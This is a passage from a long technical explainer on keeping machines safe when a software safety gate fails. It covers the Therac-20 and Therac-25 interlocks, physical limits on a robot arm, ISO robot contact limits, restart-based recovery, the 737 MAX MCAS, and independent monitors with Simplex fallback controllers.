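| April 1986, Tyler | About 25,000 rad in AECL's reconstruction | Patient died after three weeks | Data-entry race |
| January 1987, Yakima | 8,000–10,000 rad, instead of 86 | Patient died in April from related complications | Counter overflow |

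These doses are rough. When different clinics simulated the Tyler fault, they measured very different totals, because the software started the beam at a different pulse rate on each machine. The machines had an automatic shut-off, but it needed three high readings in a row and took about 0.3 seconds to act.

### Blown fuses in Chicago

After the Tyler accidents, Therac-20 users wondered whether their machines had the same problem. Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago radiotherapy centre, at first could not reproduce it. But he had noticed that, ever since the centre bought its Therac-20, fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began using it. The machine might shut down three times a week while the students were learning, then run for months without trouble.

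Borger worked out that students made many kinds of mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. He experimented with the console and found that certain editing sequences coincided with blown fuses. The cause was the same bug as at Tyler, but on the Therac-20 the circuits that monitored beam scanning kept the beam from turning on, so the patient was in no danger. Leveson and Turner conclude that the older machine's hardware interlocks "mitigated [the bug's] consequences".

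### How the safety analysis treated software

In March 1983, AECL had carried out a safety analysis of the Therac-25 using a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left out any that remained. It counted computer errors only if they came from faulty hardware or from random disturbances such as alpha particles. It gave a probability of 10<sup>−11</sup> that the computer would select the wrong energy and 4 × 10<sup>−9</sup> that it would select the wrong mode, without justifying either number. If the second figure was meant per treatment, it implies one error in 250 million treatments. The Tyler clinic had treated just over 500 patients before its first accident.

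After the Hamilton overdose, AECL suspected one of the turntable's position switches, although it could not reproduce a failure. It changed the design so that one faulty switch could no longer give a false position, and it told hospitals that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn that December, the staff ruled out an overdose partly because of this claim. Leveson suggests that AECL may have multiplied the switch's failure probability, typically 10<sup>−5</sup>, by those of the other interlocks. Such a calculation assumes that the failures are independent and does not account for software that ignores a correct reading.

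A later analysis that AECL prepared for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was more cautious. It treated any combination of software faults as a single event, so it did not count other software as protection against a problem that software had started. AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the code. The inspection found no faulty path in the functions that control scanning and select the beam's energy, but the code was too complex to give much confidence in them. AECL therefore agreed to protect both functions with interlocks that did not depend on the computer.

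### The hardware that came back

The main hardware protections in AECL's final repair plan, as Leveson and Turner list them, were:

- a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single pulse above a fixed threshold, whatever the software does
- a position sensor on the turntable, separate from the three switches, with a reading that the operator can see
- an interlock with one of the bending magnets, to ensure that the target and flattener are in place for X-rays
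- a foot switch that the operator has to hold down while certain parts of the machine move.

The plan also prevented the beam from turning on in the field-light position or between positions, and it stopped operators from resuming treatment with one key after a dose-measurement fault.

Several people had asked for some of this hardware before anyone died at Tyler. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent turntable sensor in September 1985, Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November, and the clinic's lawyer asked for one in January 1986. AECL did not install one at the time. A clinic in Vancouver had added its own interlock to check the electron gun's current, and AECL described that interlock as redundant.

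The turntable sensor might not have prevented the deaths at Tyler. The turntable there was in a permitted position that matched the treatment on the screen, but the beam was wrong. The sensor would have been more useful at Yakima, where the turntable was in the wrong place. An interlock can only act on the condition it measures, so the single-pulse circuit covers more software faults than a position sensor does. However, that circuit depends on the ion chambers, which had saturated at Tyler.

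An AECL manager told the FDA that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the 1987 Yakima overdose if AECL had installed them by then. The plan included both hardware and software changes, so the manager's claim does not show that the hardware changes alone would have been enough. But it is consistent with the idea that a check on the beam can stop a bug that the designers of the check did not know about.

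### How far the comparison holds

The two machines differed in more than their interlocks. The Therac-25 accelerated electrons to a higher energy by a new method, and its software performed far more functions. The two programs were developed from a common base but were not identical. Leveson and Turner do not give the number of Therac-20s in use or the number of treatments, so accident rates cannot be compared from their account.

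Borger's experiments matter more than any such rate. He triggered the bug on a Therac-20 and saw the protective hardware shut the machine down. That mechanism is enough to explain why this bug did not harm the older machine's patients, without relying on other differences between the machines.

The evidence covers only one bug. No source reports the Yakima counter error on a Therac-20, so the comparison does not directly test a fault in the gate's own check. It also does not give the interlocks' probability of failure on demand. Even if they had worked 100 times out of 100, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that they fail less than about 3% of the time.

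Hardware interlocks sometimes fail. In 2001, five patients in Poland received overdoses when a broken diode in an accelerator's interlock chain coincided with a power fault in its beam monitor, according to the IAEA's *Accident prevention in case of radiotherapy equipment malfunction*. A machine can also injure someone in a way that its interlocks do not detect. *Rotterdam radiotherapy accident, 1988* (Johnston, 2008) describes a patient who received 1,000 to 2,000 rad to the skin from a CGR Sagittaire, the model from which AECL and CGR developed the Therac-20. Later experiments suggested that the machine had leaked radiation.

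Leveson and Turner also warn against blaming the accidents on a coding error. They list management failures, overconfidence in software, poor software engineering and unrealistic risk assessments as contributing factors. Soon after the first overdose, the physicist at Marietta asked AECL whether the machine could fire electrons without scanning the beam, and AECL replied that it could not. A proper investigation then might have prevented the later accidents even without new interlocks. An advocate of better software could therefore argue that the case is mainly about a badly run company.

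Better management might have helped, but it would still have left AECL with software it could not fully check. Its repair after the Hamilton accident addressed a switch that had probably not failed, and its repair for the Tyler bug would not have fixed the one at Yakima. Leveson and Turner expect that "there will always be another bug". They want better software engineering, but they also advise engineers not to remove standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control. Leveson (2017) reports in *The Therac-25* that designers of aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants still often replace such hardware with software. She also points out that nearly all software-related accidents come from wrong requirements rather than coding errors, which makes the Therac bugs unusual. An interlock that measures the beam can help in either case, since it responds to an excessively strong beam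 whatever the cause.

### What the interlocks hid

The Therac-20's hardware interlocks protected patients so well that the bug went unnoticed. Users thought the machine was unreliable and had a fuse problem, and AECL reused some of its routines in the Therac-25, which lacked the same interlocks. Leveson uses the case to argue that software is safe or unsafe only in the system where it runs. The Therac-20's years of use without injury were evidence about the whole machine, including its interlocks, and could not show that its software was safe alone.

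The same can happen with a gate. Suppose the bench arm's monitor stops it whenever the gate approves a fast swing to the left. The workers notice only that the arm sometimes halts, and the gate's accident record stays perfect. If the company then reuses the gate in a cheaper arm with no monitor, the new arm will have the same sign error. Someone could have found the error by comparing each stop in the monitor's log with the command the gate had approved. In Chicago, the equivalent record was a series of blown fuses, which Borger traced to the software only after he had heard about Tyler.

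## How physical limits cap the harm when the gate passes everything

On the Therac-20, protective circuits blocked a beam that the software had set up wrongly. Suppose a machine has no such circuits and its gate passes every command. The gate's probability of failure on demand is then 1, and the machine's physical limits are the only protection left. The bench arm, for instance, cannot move faster than 2 m/s. The main advantage of physical limits is that nobody has to estimate how often the gate fails. Their weakness is that a machine can often do serious harm without reaching them.

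### What each kind of limit bounds

A motor's size and gearing limit the speed and force of the arm it drives. As an electric motor speeds up, it generates more voltage opposing its supply, until too little is left to accelerate it further. Gears then reduce that speed before it reaches the joint. This speed limit applies only when the motor alone is driving the arm, since a raised arm that drops under its own weight can go faster.

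Gears that lower an arm's top speed also increase its force. If the designers geared the bench arm down from 2 m/s to 0.5 m/s with the same motor, it could push about four times as hard. The spinning part of the motor would also add 16 times as much to the arm's effective mass as before, because that contribution grows with the square of the gear ratio. To limit both speed and force, the designers need a weaker motor or a clutch that slips above a set load.

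A mechanical stop, such as a steel block that a joint cannot pass, limits how far the arm can reach. It could keep the arm out of the half of the bench where people work, but it does not limit the arm's speed in the other half. It also has to withstand the arm hitting it at full speed.

Fuses limit current, and relief valves limit pressure. A fuse has to heat up before it melts, so it can let through a brief surge well above its rating. A relief valve holds the pressure down only if it can release fluid as fast as the pump supplies it. Unlike a gear ratio, both have to operate when needed, and a valve can stick.

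A limited store of energy or material bounds the total effect. A pump with a 5 ml syringe cannot inject 50 ml, whatever its software commands. This protects people only if the store is small compared with the amount that does harm. A 500 watt-hour battery is too large to protect anyone from the bench arm, because it holds 1.8 million joules, enough for 90,000 swings at full speed.

Inertia limits how fast things change. A warehouse heats up slowly, which gives other protection time to act, but a light robot arm reaches full speed in a fraction of a second, so there is much less time to stop it.

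### Limits that are software again

Some limits that look physical are set in software. The drive, which is the electronics that feed current to a motor, usually contains a processor, and its maximum speed and torque are then numbers in memory. Such a limit is still worth having because it may hold when the gate fails, but it is in effect a second gate and can have its own bugs. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* lists mechanical, electro-mechanical and software-based limits on motion separately.

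A designer can tell a physical limit from a software limit by asking what would have to happen for the machine to exceed it. If one wrong number in memory is enough, the limit is software. A gear ratio is a physical limit because no command can change the number of teeth on a gear, although the gear can still break.

The distinction matters for collaborative robots, which are built to work beside people without a fence. Some of these robots estimate contact force from motor currents and stop when it is too high. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) report in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* that this reaction comes too late to reduce the first peak of force by much, so it mainly limits the squeezing afterwards. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* warns against the belief that such robots are safe by design. The 2025 revision of the robot standard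 ISO 10218-2 therefore applies the word "collaborative" only to particular applications, no longer to robots.

### The bench arm at three speeds

A mass *m* moving at speed *v* has kinetic energy ½*mv*². For the bench arm's 10 kg, that is 0.31 J at the gate's limit of 0.25 m/s and 20 J at the motors' limit of 2 m/s, which is about the energy of a 1 kg hammer after a two-metre fall. If the gate passes everything, a collision can therefore have up to 64 times the energy the designers intended.

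A drivetrain that capped the speed at 0.5 m/s would cut the worst-case energy by a factor of 16, to 1.25 J, without any change to the gate. The same hammer reaches that energy after falling 13 cm. The reduction assumes that the effective mass stays at 10 kg, so the designers would have to choose a slower or smaller motor instead of adding gears.

Whether a contact hurts someone depends on its shape as well as its energy, because a sharp object concentrates the load. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* notes that a needle causes sharp pain at an energy where a foam ball causes little or none. Thumm and colleagues use an energy limit of 0.49 J for a blunt surface hitting a hand, but only 0.02 J for an edge pressing on a hand that cannot move away. The second limit rests on the assumption that human skin behaves like the skin on an animal's dew claws.

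At 0.25 m/s, the bench arm is within the first limit but has about 15 times the energy allowed by the second, 0.02 J. To stay under 0.02 J, it would have to move at about 6 cm/s. A working gate that checked only the speed limit would let the arm carry a sharp tool at four times that speed.

### The robot standard's contact limits

ISO revised ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, in February 2025. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the European Union listed it as a harmonised standard on 7 September 2026, so robots that follow it count as meeting the EU safety requirements it covers. The standard's second part keeps the contact limits from the earlier specification ISO/TS 15066 unchanged.

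These limits are maximum forces and pressures for different parts of the body. They come largely from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the person felt pain. Pain normally starts below the level that causes injury, so a limit based on pain leaves some margin. However, the German accident insurers' association DGUV (2019) noted that most of the ISO/TS 15066 limits were provisional, because the committee had lacked a complete set of verified values.

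For a blow that lasts under half a second and doesn't trap the body part, ISO/TS 15066 permits twice the force it allows on a trapped part, except on the skull, forehead and face. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists trapping limits of 140 N for the chest, 130 N for the skull and forehead, and 65 N for the face.

To turn these forces into speeds, the standard models a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents soft tissue with stiffness *k*. The robot has effective mass *m*<sub>R</sub> and the body part has effective mass *m*<sub>H</sub>. As the spring compresses, it takes up the energy of their relative motion, and the force peaks when both masses move at the same speed. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* sets that energy equal to the energy in the spring:

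½*μv*² = *F*²/2*k*, where *μ* = *m*<sub>R</sub>*m*<sub>H</sub>/(*m*<sub>R</sub> + *m*<sub>H</sub>).

The peak force is therefore *F* = *v*√(*kμ*). If the body part is trapped and cannot move, *m*<sub>H</sub> is in effect infinite and *μ* equals the robot's own effective mass. The standard's formula does not make this adjustment, but *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* argues that it should.

The table applies the model to the bench arm. It uses a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a mass of 40 kg for the chest, and 75 N/mm and 4.4 kg for the face.

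| Arm speed | Kinetic energy | Peak force, chest free to move | Peak force, chest trapped | Peak force, face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s (gate's limit) | 0.31 J | 112 N | 125 N | 120 N |
| 0.5 m/s (slower drivetrain) | 1.25 J | 224 N | 250 N | 239 N |
| 2 m/s (motors' limit) | 20 J | 894 N | 1,000 N | 957 N |
| Permitted force | – | 280 N | 140 N | 65 N |

At 2 m/s, the arm exceeds every limit, by a factor of 3 for a free chest and nearly 15 for the face. At 0.5 m/s, a blow to a free chest is within the limit, but a blow to a trapped chest is not. The slower drivetrain divides the energy by 16 but the force only by 4, because force rises in proportion to speed. The slower drivetrain therefore makes a gate failure much less dangerous, but some contacts still exceed the standard's limits.

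Under the model, the speed limit for this arm hitting a face is only about 0.14 m/s, so even the gate's intended limit is too fast. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, notes that ISO/TS 15066 does not allow impacts to the head and neck at all. The energy limit for the face is also open to dispute. Thumm and colleagues take a limit of 0.11 J from the standard, but a force of 65 N on a spring of 75 N/mm stores only 0.03 J.

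The model covers the collision only up to its peak, but a faulty gate may let the controller keep pushing after that. Motors that can push steadily with 300 N can keep that force on a trapped chest, however slowly the arm was moving when it touched. Only a limit on the motors' force, or something that stops them, prevents this.

### A class of robot judged without its software

The 2025 standard has a category that matches the worst case of a failed gate. As Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, explain, a Class I robot must meet three conditions:

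- its moving parts weigh 10 kg or less
- its tool mount cannot exceed 250 mm/s
- it cannot exert more than 50 N.

The manufacturer has to judge these by the most the arm can do when no robot function or safety function limits it, so a software speed limit does not count. The bench arm would fail at 2 m/s, and would still fail if its top speed were cut to 0.5 m/s.

In return, the standard sets lower requirements for a Class I robot's safety functions. It grades safety functions by how rarely they may fail dangerously, from *a*, the weakest grade, to *e*. Class I robots need only grade *b*, while other robots usually need *d*. One way to meet grade *d* is to show fewer than 4.43 × 10<sup>−7</sup> dangerous failures per hour, which is less than about one every 2.3 million hours. The standard thus allows a less reliable gate when the hardware is too weak to do much harm.

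The classification covers the arm without its tool. A force of 50 N spread over half a square centimetre, the smallest area the test allows, produces a pressure of 100 N/cm², which is below the onset of pain. The same force behind a one-square-millimetre screwdriver tip produces 5,000 N/cm². Ferraro and colleagues point out that a dangerous application may need a better grade than *b*, so whoever builds the complete system has to assess it again.

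### Using inertia to buy time

If a machine changes slowly, its designers may not need weak actuators, as long as they can regain control before it reaches a dangerous state. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to do this even if an attacker has taken over the whole computer, including any gate that runs on it.

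A separate timer restarts the computer, which reloads its original software from read-only memory. All network and debugging connections stay closed at first. A simple safety controller steadies the machine while another program calculates how long the computer can safely run before the next restart. The program sends this time to the timer, which accepts only one setting per restart. The connections then open and the main controller takes over.

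The calculation assumes that an untrusted controller, UC, will send the worst commands that the actuators can carry out. Let *S* be the set of states that break no safety rule. Let *R* be the smaller set of states from which the safety controller, SC, can keep the machine in *S* indefinitely. The machine is now in state *x*. The next restart begins after a time *δ*<sub>r</sub> and takes *T*<sub>r</sub>, so the reboot is complete at *τ* = *δ*<sub>r</sub> + *T*<sub>r</sub>. The safety controller then has a time *T*<sub>α</sub> to recover. Writing Reach for the set of states the machine could get to, the three conditions are:

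1. Whatever the untrusted controller does, the machine breaks no safety rule before the reboot is complete: Reach(*x*, UC, up to *τ*) ⊆ *S*.
2. From any state *X* that the machine could be in at that moment, the safety controller can recover without breaking a rule on the way: Reach(*X*, SC, up to *T*<sub>α</sub>) ⊆ *S*.
3. At the end of the recovery, the machine is in a state where the safety controller can keep it safe from then on: Reach(*X*, SC, at *T*<sub>α</sub>) ⊆ *R*.

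If no restart time meets all three conditions, the safety controller stays in charge until the machine is far enough from danger.

Abdi and colleagues applied the method to a small laboratory helicopter and a simulated warehouse. The helicopter has two fans and can move in three ways. For safety, the fans must not hit the surface below. The warehouse temperature must stay between 20 and 30 °C.

| | Laboratory helicopter | Simulated warehouse |
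|---|---|---|
| Longest safe time before a restart | 1.23 seconds | 6,235 seconds (about 1 hour 44 minutes) |
| Reboot time | 0.39 seconds (measured) | 10 seconds (assumed) |
| Average share of time with the main controller running | 64.3% | 99.9% |

In the harshest helicopter test, an attacker took over as soon as the connections opened, then switched off the fans. The helicopter never hit the surface, but it made no progress on its route because the computer spent most of its time rebooting or recovering. The helicopter also survived two other attacks, one that killed the main control program and another that falsified the sensor readings inside the computer. In the warehouse test, it was 45 °C outside and 25 °C inside, and the attacker turned on both heaters. The computer restarted before the room reached 30 °C, and the safety controller then brought the temperature back down.

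These results depend on bounded actuators. The warehouse's room heater could supply at most 800 watts and its floor heater 115 watts, and a stronger heater would have left less time. Abdi and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot touch the sensors, the actuators, the timer or the read-only memory, and that the software behaves correctly while the connections are closed.

A restart removes an intruder but reloads a bug. The method can still limit the harm from a faulty gate, because its conditions account for any command that reaches the actuators, whether it comes from an attacker or a bug. But the safety controller and the program that calculates the restart time must not share the bug. If the safety controller sent its commands through a gate with a sign error, every restart would reload the error.

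The restart's trigger also matters. In *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart*, Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018) use restarts to handle software faults. A timer reboots the computer when the checking module or the backup controller fails to produce output on time. This catches a gate that crashes but not one that gives the wrong answer on time, and they assume that their gate is verified and free of faults. The 2017 design restarts at the set time whether or not anything seems wrong.

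Inertia would not slow the bench arm enough to allow time for a reboot. Suppose a colleague's hand is 10 cm from the stationary arm. Accelerating at 5 m/s², the arm reaches the hand in 0.2 seconds and hits it at 1 m/s. A computer that rebooted as quickly as the helicopter's would be only halfway through its reboot by then.

### A limit on each action and a limit on the total

Limiting the power of the warehouse heaters does not by itself limit the temperature. Given enough time, 800 watts can overheat the room, and the method works because the restart limits the time. Similarly, if a gate allows the bench arm to move at most 2 cm per command, 50 commands can move it a metre. If each action has an effect of at most *a* and the controller can repeat it *n* times, the total effect can reach *n* × *a*.

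Boeing's 737 MAX had a limit of this kind on its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow. MCAS did this by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Early in development, Boeing limited each activation to 0.6 degrees. Engineers later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that MCAS would also work at low speed, where the same movement has less effect. The stabiliser's full nose-down travel was a little under 5 degrees, so two activations could use all of it if nobody countered them.

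MCAS could also activate repeatedly. It stopped if the pilots moved the stabiliser back with the switches on their control columns, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switches. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, a single faulty sensor kept indicating that the aircraft was pitched too steeply. MCAS pushed the nose down and the crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. All 189 people on board died. A second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killed 157 people.

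The stabiliser had a physical limit at the end of its travel, but it was too far out to help, because the pilots could not hold the nose up when the stabiliser was near its nose-down stop. Boeing could not simply have moved the stop inwards, since pilots need a wide range of stabiliser positions to balance the aircraft at different speeds and loads.

Boeing's revised software, which the US regulator approved in November 2020, compares two sensors. It activates only once each time they indicate too steep an angle, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the column. The last two changes limit the total effect, but they are still implemented in software. The jump from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees shows how easily a software limit can be raised. A safety assessment that relies on such a limit has to be redone whenever the limit changes.

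### The cost of a harmless machine

Designers could make the bench arm harmless by making it very slow and weak, but it might then be useless. Thumm and colleagues measured part of this loss of usefulness. They recorded six people doing five tasks at a bench, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and simulated a robot working beside them. With a permanent cap of 0.25 m/s, the robot completed 38.5% of the movement it would have made at full speed. With a rule to stop whenever anyone came within 1.17 m of its base, it completed 6.8%.

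Their own method achieved 92.6% by slowing the robot only when it could hit a person with dangerous energy. This depends on motion tracking and on software that predicts where the person could be, so a fault in either could remove the protection. A fixed physical cap would still protect the person after such a fault, but it would limit the robot's speed all day, even with nobody in the room.

*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* calculates a similar loss of speed for the Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm. The arm can move at 2.2 m/s on average if the only possible collision is known to be with a hand that is free to move. If its designers have to assume that it may trap someone's face, the limit is 0.10 m/s, less than a twentieth of that speed.

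A designer can keep physical limits from getting in the way of useful work by matching the hardware to the job. An arm that only fetches screwdrivers does not need motors that could lift a car battery. This is harder with a general-purpose robot, which is sold on its ability to do many jobs, including heavy ones.

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots, sued the company in a federal court in California in November 2025. He alleged that it had fired him for warning executives that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. According to his complaint, a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash a quarter of an inch deep in a steel refrigerator door, and impact tests had measured forces 20 times the threshold of pain. Figure denied the allegations and said it had fired him for poor performance.

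If the alleged forces are right, the robot's physical limits allow far more force than a person can safely withstand, so the people around it depend on software or on something else that stops it in time. The industrial contact limits would not settle what is acceptable in a home, because ISO 10218-2 excludes places where "the public or non-working adults have access" (ISO, 2025). *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in AI-driven robots, argues that checks on an AI's decisions supplement mechanical interlocks and soft contact rather than replace them. A robot that lifts heavy loads in a kitchen has to be strong enough to hurt someone, so something other than its gate has to detect dangerous movement and cut the power.

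## How independent monitors and interlocks stop a machine after the gate fails

An independent monitor can stop a dangerous movement that the gate let through if the monitor has its own sensor, its own processor or relay, and its own means of cutting the power. It must also check how the machine behaves, because a second check of the gate's commands can repeat the gate's mistake.

### What the monitor needs for itself

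If the bench arm's gate has the sign error and passes a swing to the left at 1.5 m/s, a second copy of the gate's code will pass it too. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) likewise argues that plain duplication gives little protection against design faults in machines with learned components. A monitor can avoid the problem by measuring how far the joint turns in either direction every few milliseconds, without reading the command.

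The Stuxnet worm showed why a monitor's measurements should come from a separate sensor. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) describes how the worm reprogrammed the industrial controllers that ran certain motors. In one instance, it set a motor's frequency to 1,410 Hz, then 2 Hz, then 1,604 Hz, when the normal range was 807 to 1,210 Hz. The information reaching the operators still showed everything working correctly. A speed sensor on the motor shaft, wired to a separate relay, would not have relied on the infected controller.

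The monitor also needs a direct connection to the drive power and the brakes. If it could only send stop requests to the gate, it couldn't stop the machine once the gate had crashed.

For the bench arm, a reasonable rule is to trip, meaning to trigger a stop, when there is weight on the floor mat and the arm is moving faster than 0.30 m/s. The margin above the gate's limit of 0.25 m/s keeps small overshoots and sensor noise from stopping the arm all day. This rule covers most of the gate faults described earlier:

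| Fault in or around the gate | Does the monitor stop the arm? |
|---|---|
| Sign error, or a limit in the wrong units | Yes, above 0.30 m/s |
| Colleague arrives after the check | Yes, once they step on the mat |
| Frozen camera | Yes, because the mat does not use the camera |
| Calibration routine that skips the gate | Yes, because the monitor measures motion from any source |
| Crash with the last command in force | Yes, if that command was for more than 0.30 m/s |
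| Phone lowered into water at a permitted speed | No |

An interlock can be even simpler. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes limiting devices that stop a robot at the edge of its permitted space, independently of its control program. It also describes a three-position switch that a worker holds while teaching a robot inside its fence. The robot can move only while the worker keeps the switch in the middle position. It stops if the worker lets go or squeezes harder, the two things a frightened person is likely to do.

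### A trip, step by step

On the bench arm, a trip has five steps:

1. **Measure.** The monitor's sensor reads the joint speed, and the mat registers a person's weight.
2. **Compare.** The monitor's processor finds that the speed is above 0.30 m/s.
3. **Cut the drive power.** The monitor disables the electronics that feed the motors.
4. **Brake.** The brakes lose the current that was holding them open, and springs close them.
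5. **Hold.** The arm stays still until someone resets the monitor and then gives a separate command to start.

The third step is hard because a processor usually runs the drive, and that processor may be the faulty part. *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual solution, *safe torque off*. To turn a motor, the drive must switch a set of power transistors on and off in a complex pattern. In a common design, small components called optocouplers carry this pattern from the processor to the transistors as light. Safe torque off removes the optocouplers' supply voltage. The processor can still produce the pattern, but the pattern no longer reaches the transistors, so the motor cannot keep turning under power.

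Random transistor faults cannot reproduce the pattern either. At worst, Werner and colleagues expect two simultaneous faults to make the motor jerk, by up to half a turn if it has one pair of magnetic poles. Behind a 100:1 gearbox, that moves a robot's joint by less than two degrees.

The drive maker Schneider Electric warns in a manual that the motor coasts after safe torque off and that the holding brake takes time to close. A raised arm that fell freely for 40 ms before its brake closed would drop 8 mm and reach 0.39 m/s, which is faster than the monitor's limit.

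### How fast the monitor has to be

A monitor prevents harm if it detects the danger, reacts and stops the machine before the harm would have happened:

*t*<sub>detect</sub> + *t*<sub>react</sub> + *t*<sub>stop</sub> < *t*<sub>harm</sub>.

Here *t*<sub>harm</sub> is the time the machine would take to hurt someone if nothing intervened.

Suppose the bench arm is accelerating at 5 m/s² when it passes 0.30 m/s, and the brakes take effect 60 ms later. If the motors keep pushing until then, the arm reaches 0.60 m/s and 1.8 J of kinetic energy, nearly six times its energy at the gate's speed limit. Under the robot standard's collision model, a blow at that speed peaks at about 270 N on a chest that is free to move, just within the permitted 280 N. On a trapped chest it peaks at 300 N, more than twice the lower limit for that case.

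A drivetrain that cannot exceed 0.5 m/s would limit the arm's kinetic energy to 1.25 J, even if the monitor were much slower. Cutting power sooner also reduces the energy. If the motors lost power after 20 ms and the brakes closed 40 ms later, the arm would coast at 0.40 m/s with 0.8 J.

The timing condition is cautious because braking also delays the machine's arrival. In the earlier example, a hand is 10 cm from the stationary arm, which would hit it after 200 ms without the monitor. With the monitor, the arm takes 60 ms to reach the trip speed, another 60 ms to start braking and 120 ms to stop. The total of 240 ms exceeds 200 ms, so the condition fails, yet the arm stops after 72 mm, 28 mm short of the hand. If the hand is only 5 cm away, the arm hits it, but at 0.47 m/s instead of 0.71 m/s, which reduces the energy from 2.5 J to 1.1 J.

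The position of the mat also has to allow for people moving. When the bench is empty, the robot arm may properly be travelling at 2 m/s as someone walks up to it at 1.5 m/s. From the moment they step on the mat, the robot arm needs 0.46 seconds and 52 cm to stop, and they walk 69 cm in that time. The edge of the mat therefore has to be at least 1.2 m from the nearest point the robot arm can be at, plus the length of a person's outstretched arm and hand. OSHA applies the same principle to limiting devices by including in the robot's restricted space the distance it can travel after the device has acted.

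### Watchdogs and second channels

A *watchdog timer* detects whether the gate is still running, which a speed monitor cannot do. The software has to reset the timer at regular intervals, and if it fails to, the timer runs out and stops or restarts the machine's computer.

A half-working program might keep resetting the watchdog timer. In the design by Jagtap and colleagues, the checking module and the backup controller stamp their output with the number of the current control cycle. A separate task resets the timer only if the numbers match, so old output left in memory won't reset it.

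The monitor can fail too, and if its only processor hangs, nobody may notice until the arm is moving too fast. Werner and colleagues report that a stop signal that passes through a single microprocessor can reach at most grade *b* on the standard's scale, whereas most machines need a higher grade. The usual remedy is a *two-channel* circuit, which has two sensors, two processors and two ways to cut the power. The processors compare their data, and either can stop the machine on its own. For example, turning a motor requires transistors from both an upper and a lower group, so one channel can block the upper group and the other can block the lower.

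*An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System* (Wen and Tan, 2026) describes a prototype of such a circuit for autonomous vehicles, built with support from the Volvo Group. It uses two different types of processor, each with its own wires from the stop button. Every 5 ms, each processor sends the other a short message with its state, a counter and a checksum. If the messages stop or the two processors disagree for 30 ms, the channel that detects the problem enters an error state.

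Each processor also has a 50 ms watchdog. One is a hardware timer, but the other is a software counter running on the processor it is supposed to check, so it stops counting if that processor stops completely. The other channel would still detect the missing messages within 30 ms.

Wen and Tan calculate that their circuit reaches grade *d*, but the prototype drives indicator lights and does not cut power. In the error state, a channel turns off both its stop signal and its "good" signal. The final stage, which still has to be added, must therefore cut power whenever "good" is missing, because a stage that waited for a stop signal would let the vehicle keep running with a broken safety channel. The two processors also share a chip, which raises the separate problem of faults that disable both channels.

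### When stopping is the wrong thing to do

The electrical standard for machinery distinguishes three ways of stopping, which put different amounts of trust in the drive:

| Stop category | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power at once | The machine coasts, or a raised load falls |
| 1 | The drive slows the machine, then loses power | The drive may fail to slow it |
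| 2 | The drive slows the machine and holds it still under power | The drive may start it again |

A category 1 stop is often quicker than coasting, but some drives cut the power only after a fixed delay. Werner and colleagues warn that nothing monitors the motor during this delay and that a faulty drive could speed it up. The bench arm could go from 0.30 m/s to its full 2 m/s in 0.34 seconds, well within a half-second delay. A safer version monitors the slowdown and cuts the power as soon as the machine stops slowing as expected. Werner and colleagues consider this version essential for a sugar centrifuge, whose drum weighs tons and could break loose if the centrifuge were unbalanced and sped up instead of stopping.

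Sometimes a machine cannot stop safely. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, point out that a robot that abandons a task may still be holding a full container, which it has to steady or put down. They also note that a robot can detect a danger too late to respond safely. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that factories define approved exit states for their robots in advance, because stopping an action midway can create new risks.

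A robot carrying a hot pan might lower it onto the nearest clear surface before stopping. The monitor would allow a few seconds for this, check that the pan was moving as planned, and cut the power if it was not. The commands for lowering the pan need a path to the motors that does not go through the gate, or the fault that tripped the monitor could also keep the robot from putting the pan down. That path needs its own limits, which must be simple enough to check.

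### Simplex: a simple controller takes over

An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so it needs a fallback controller that can keep it flying. The Simplex architecture provides one. A complex controller normally runs the machine, and a decision module switches to a simple, verified controller that can keep the machine safe when the complex one is about to cause a dangerous state. According to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module can also switch back once the machine is safe and stable.

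The simple controller does not have to complete the system's original task. According to *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance*, reduced functions may be enough to keep a system safe after a fault. For example, the F-16's collision-avoidance manoeuvre only has to take the aircraft clear of the ground.

The difficult part is deciding when to switch. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* describes one method, which approximates the machine's motion by a linear equation,

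*ẋ* = *Ax* + *Bu*,

where *x* is the machine's state, *u* is the command, and the matrices *A* and *B* describe how the machine responds. Engineers design the simple controller for this equation. They then calculate a region around the resting state from which that controller can always bring the machine back without breaking a safety rule. The region is an ellipsoid, the set of states for which *x*<sup>T</sup>*Px* is below a fixed value, and *P* is a matrix that sets its shape. As long as the state is well inside the ellipsoid, any controller may run. When it nears the boundary, the simple controller takes over.

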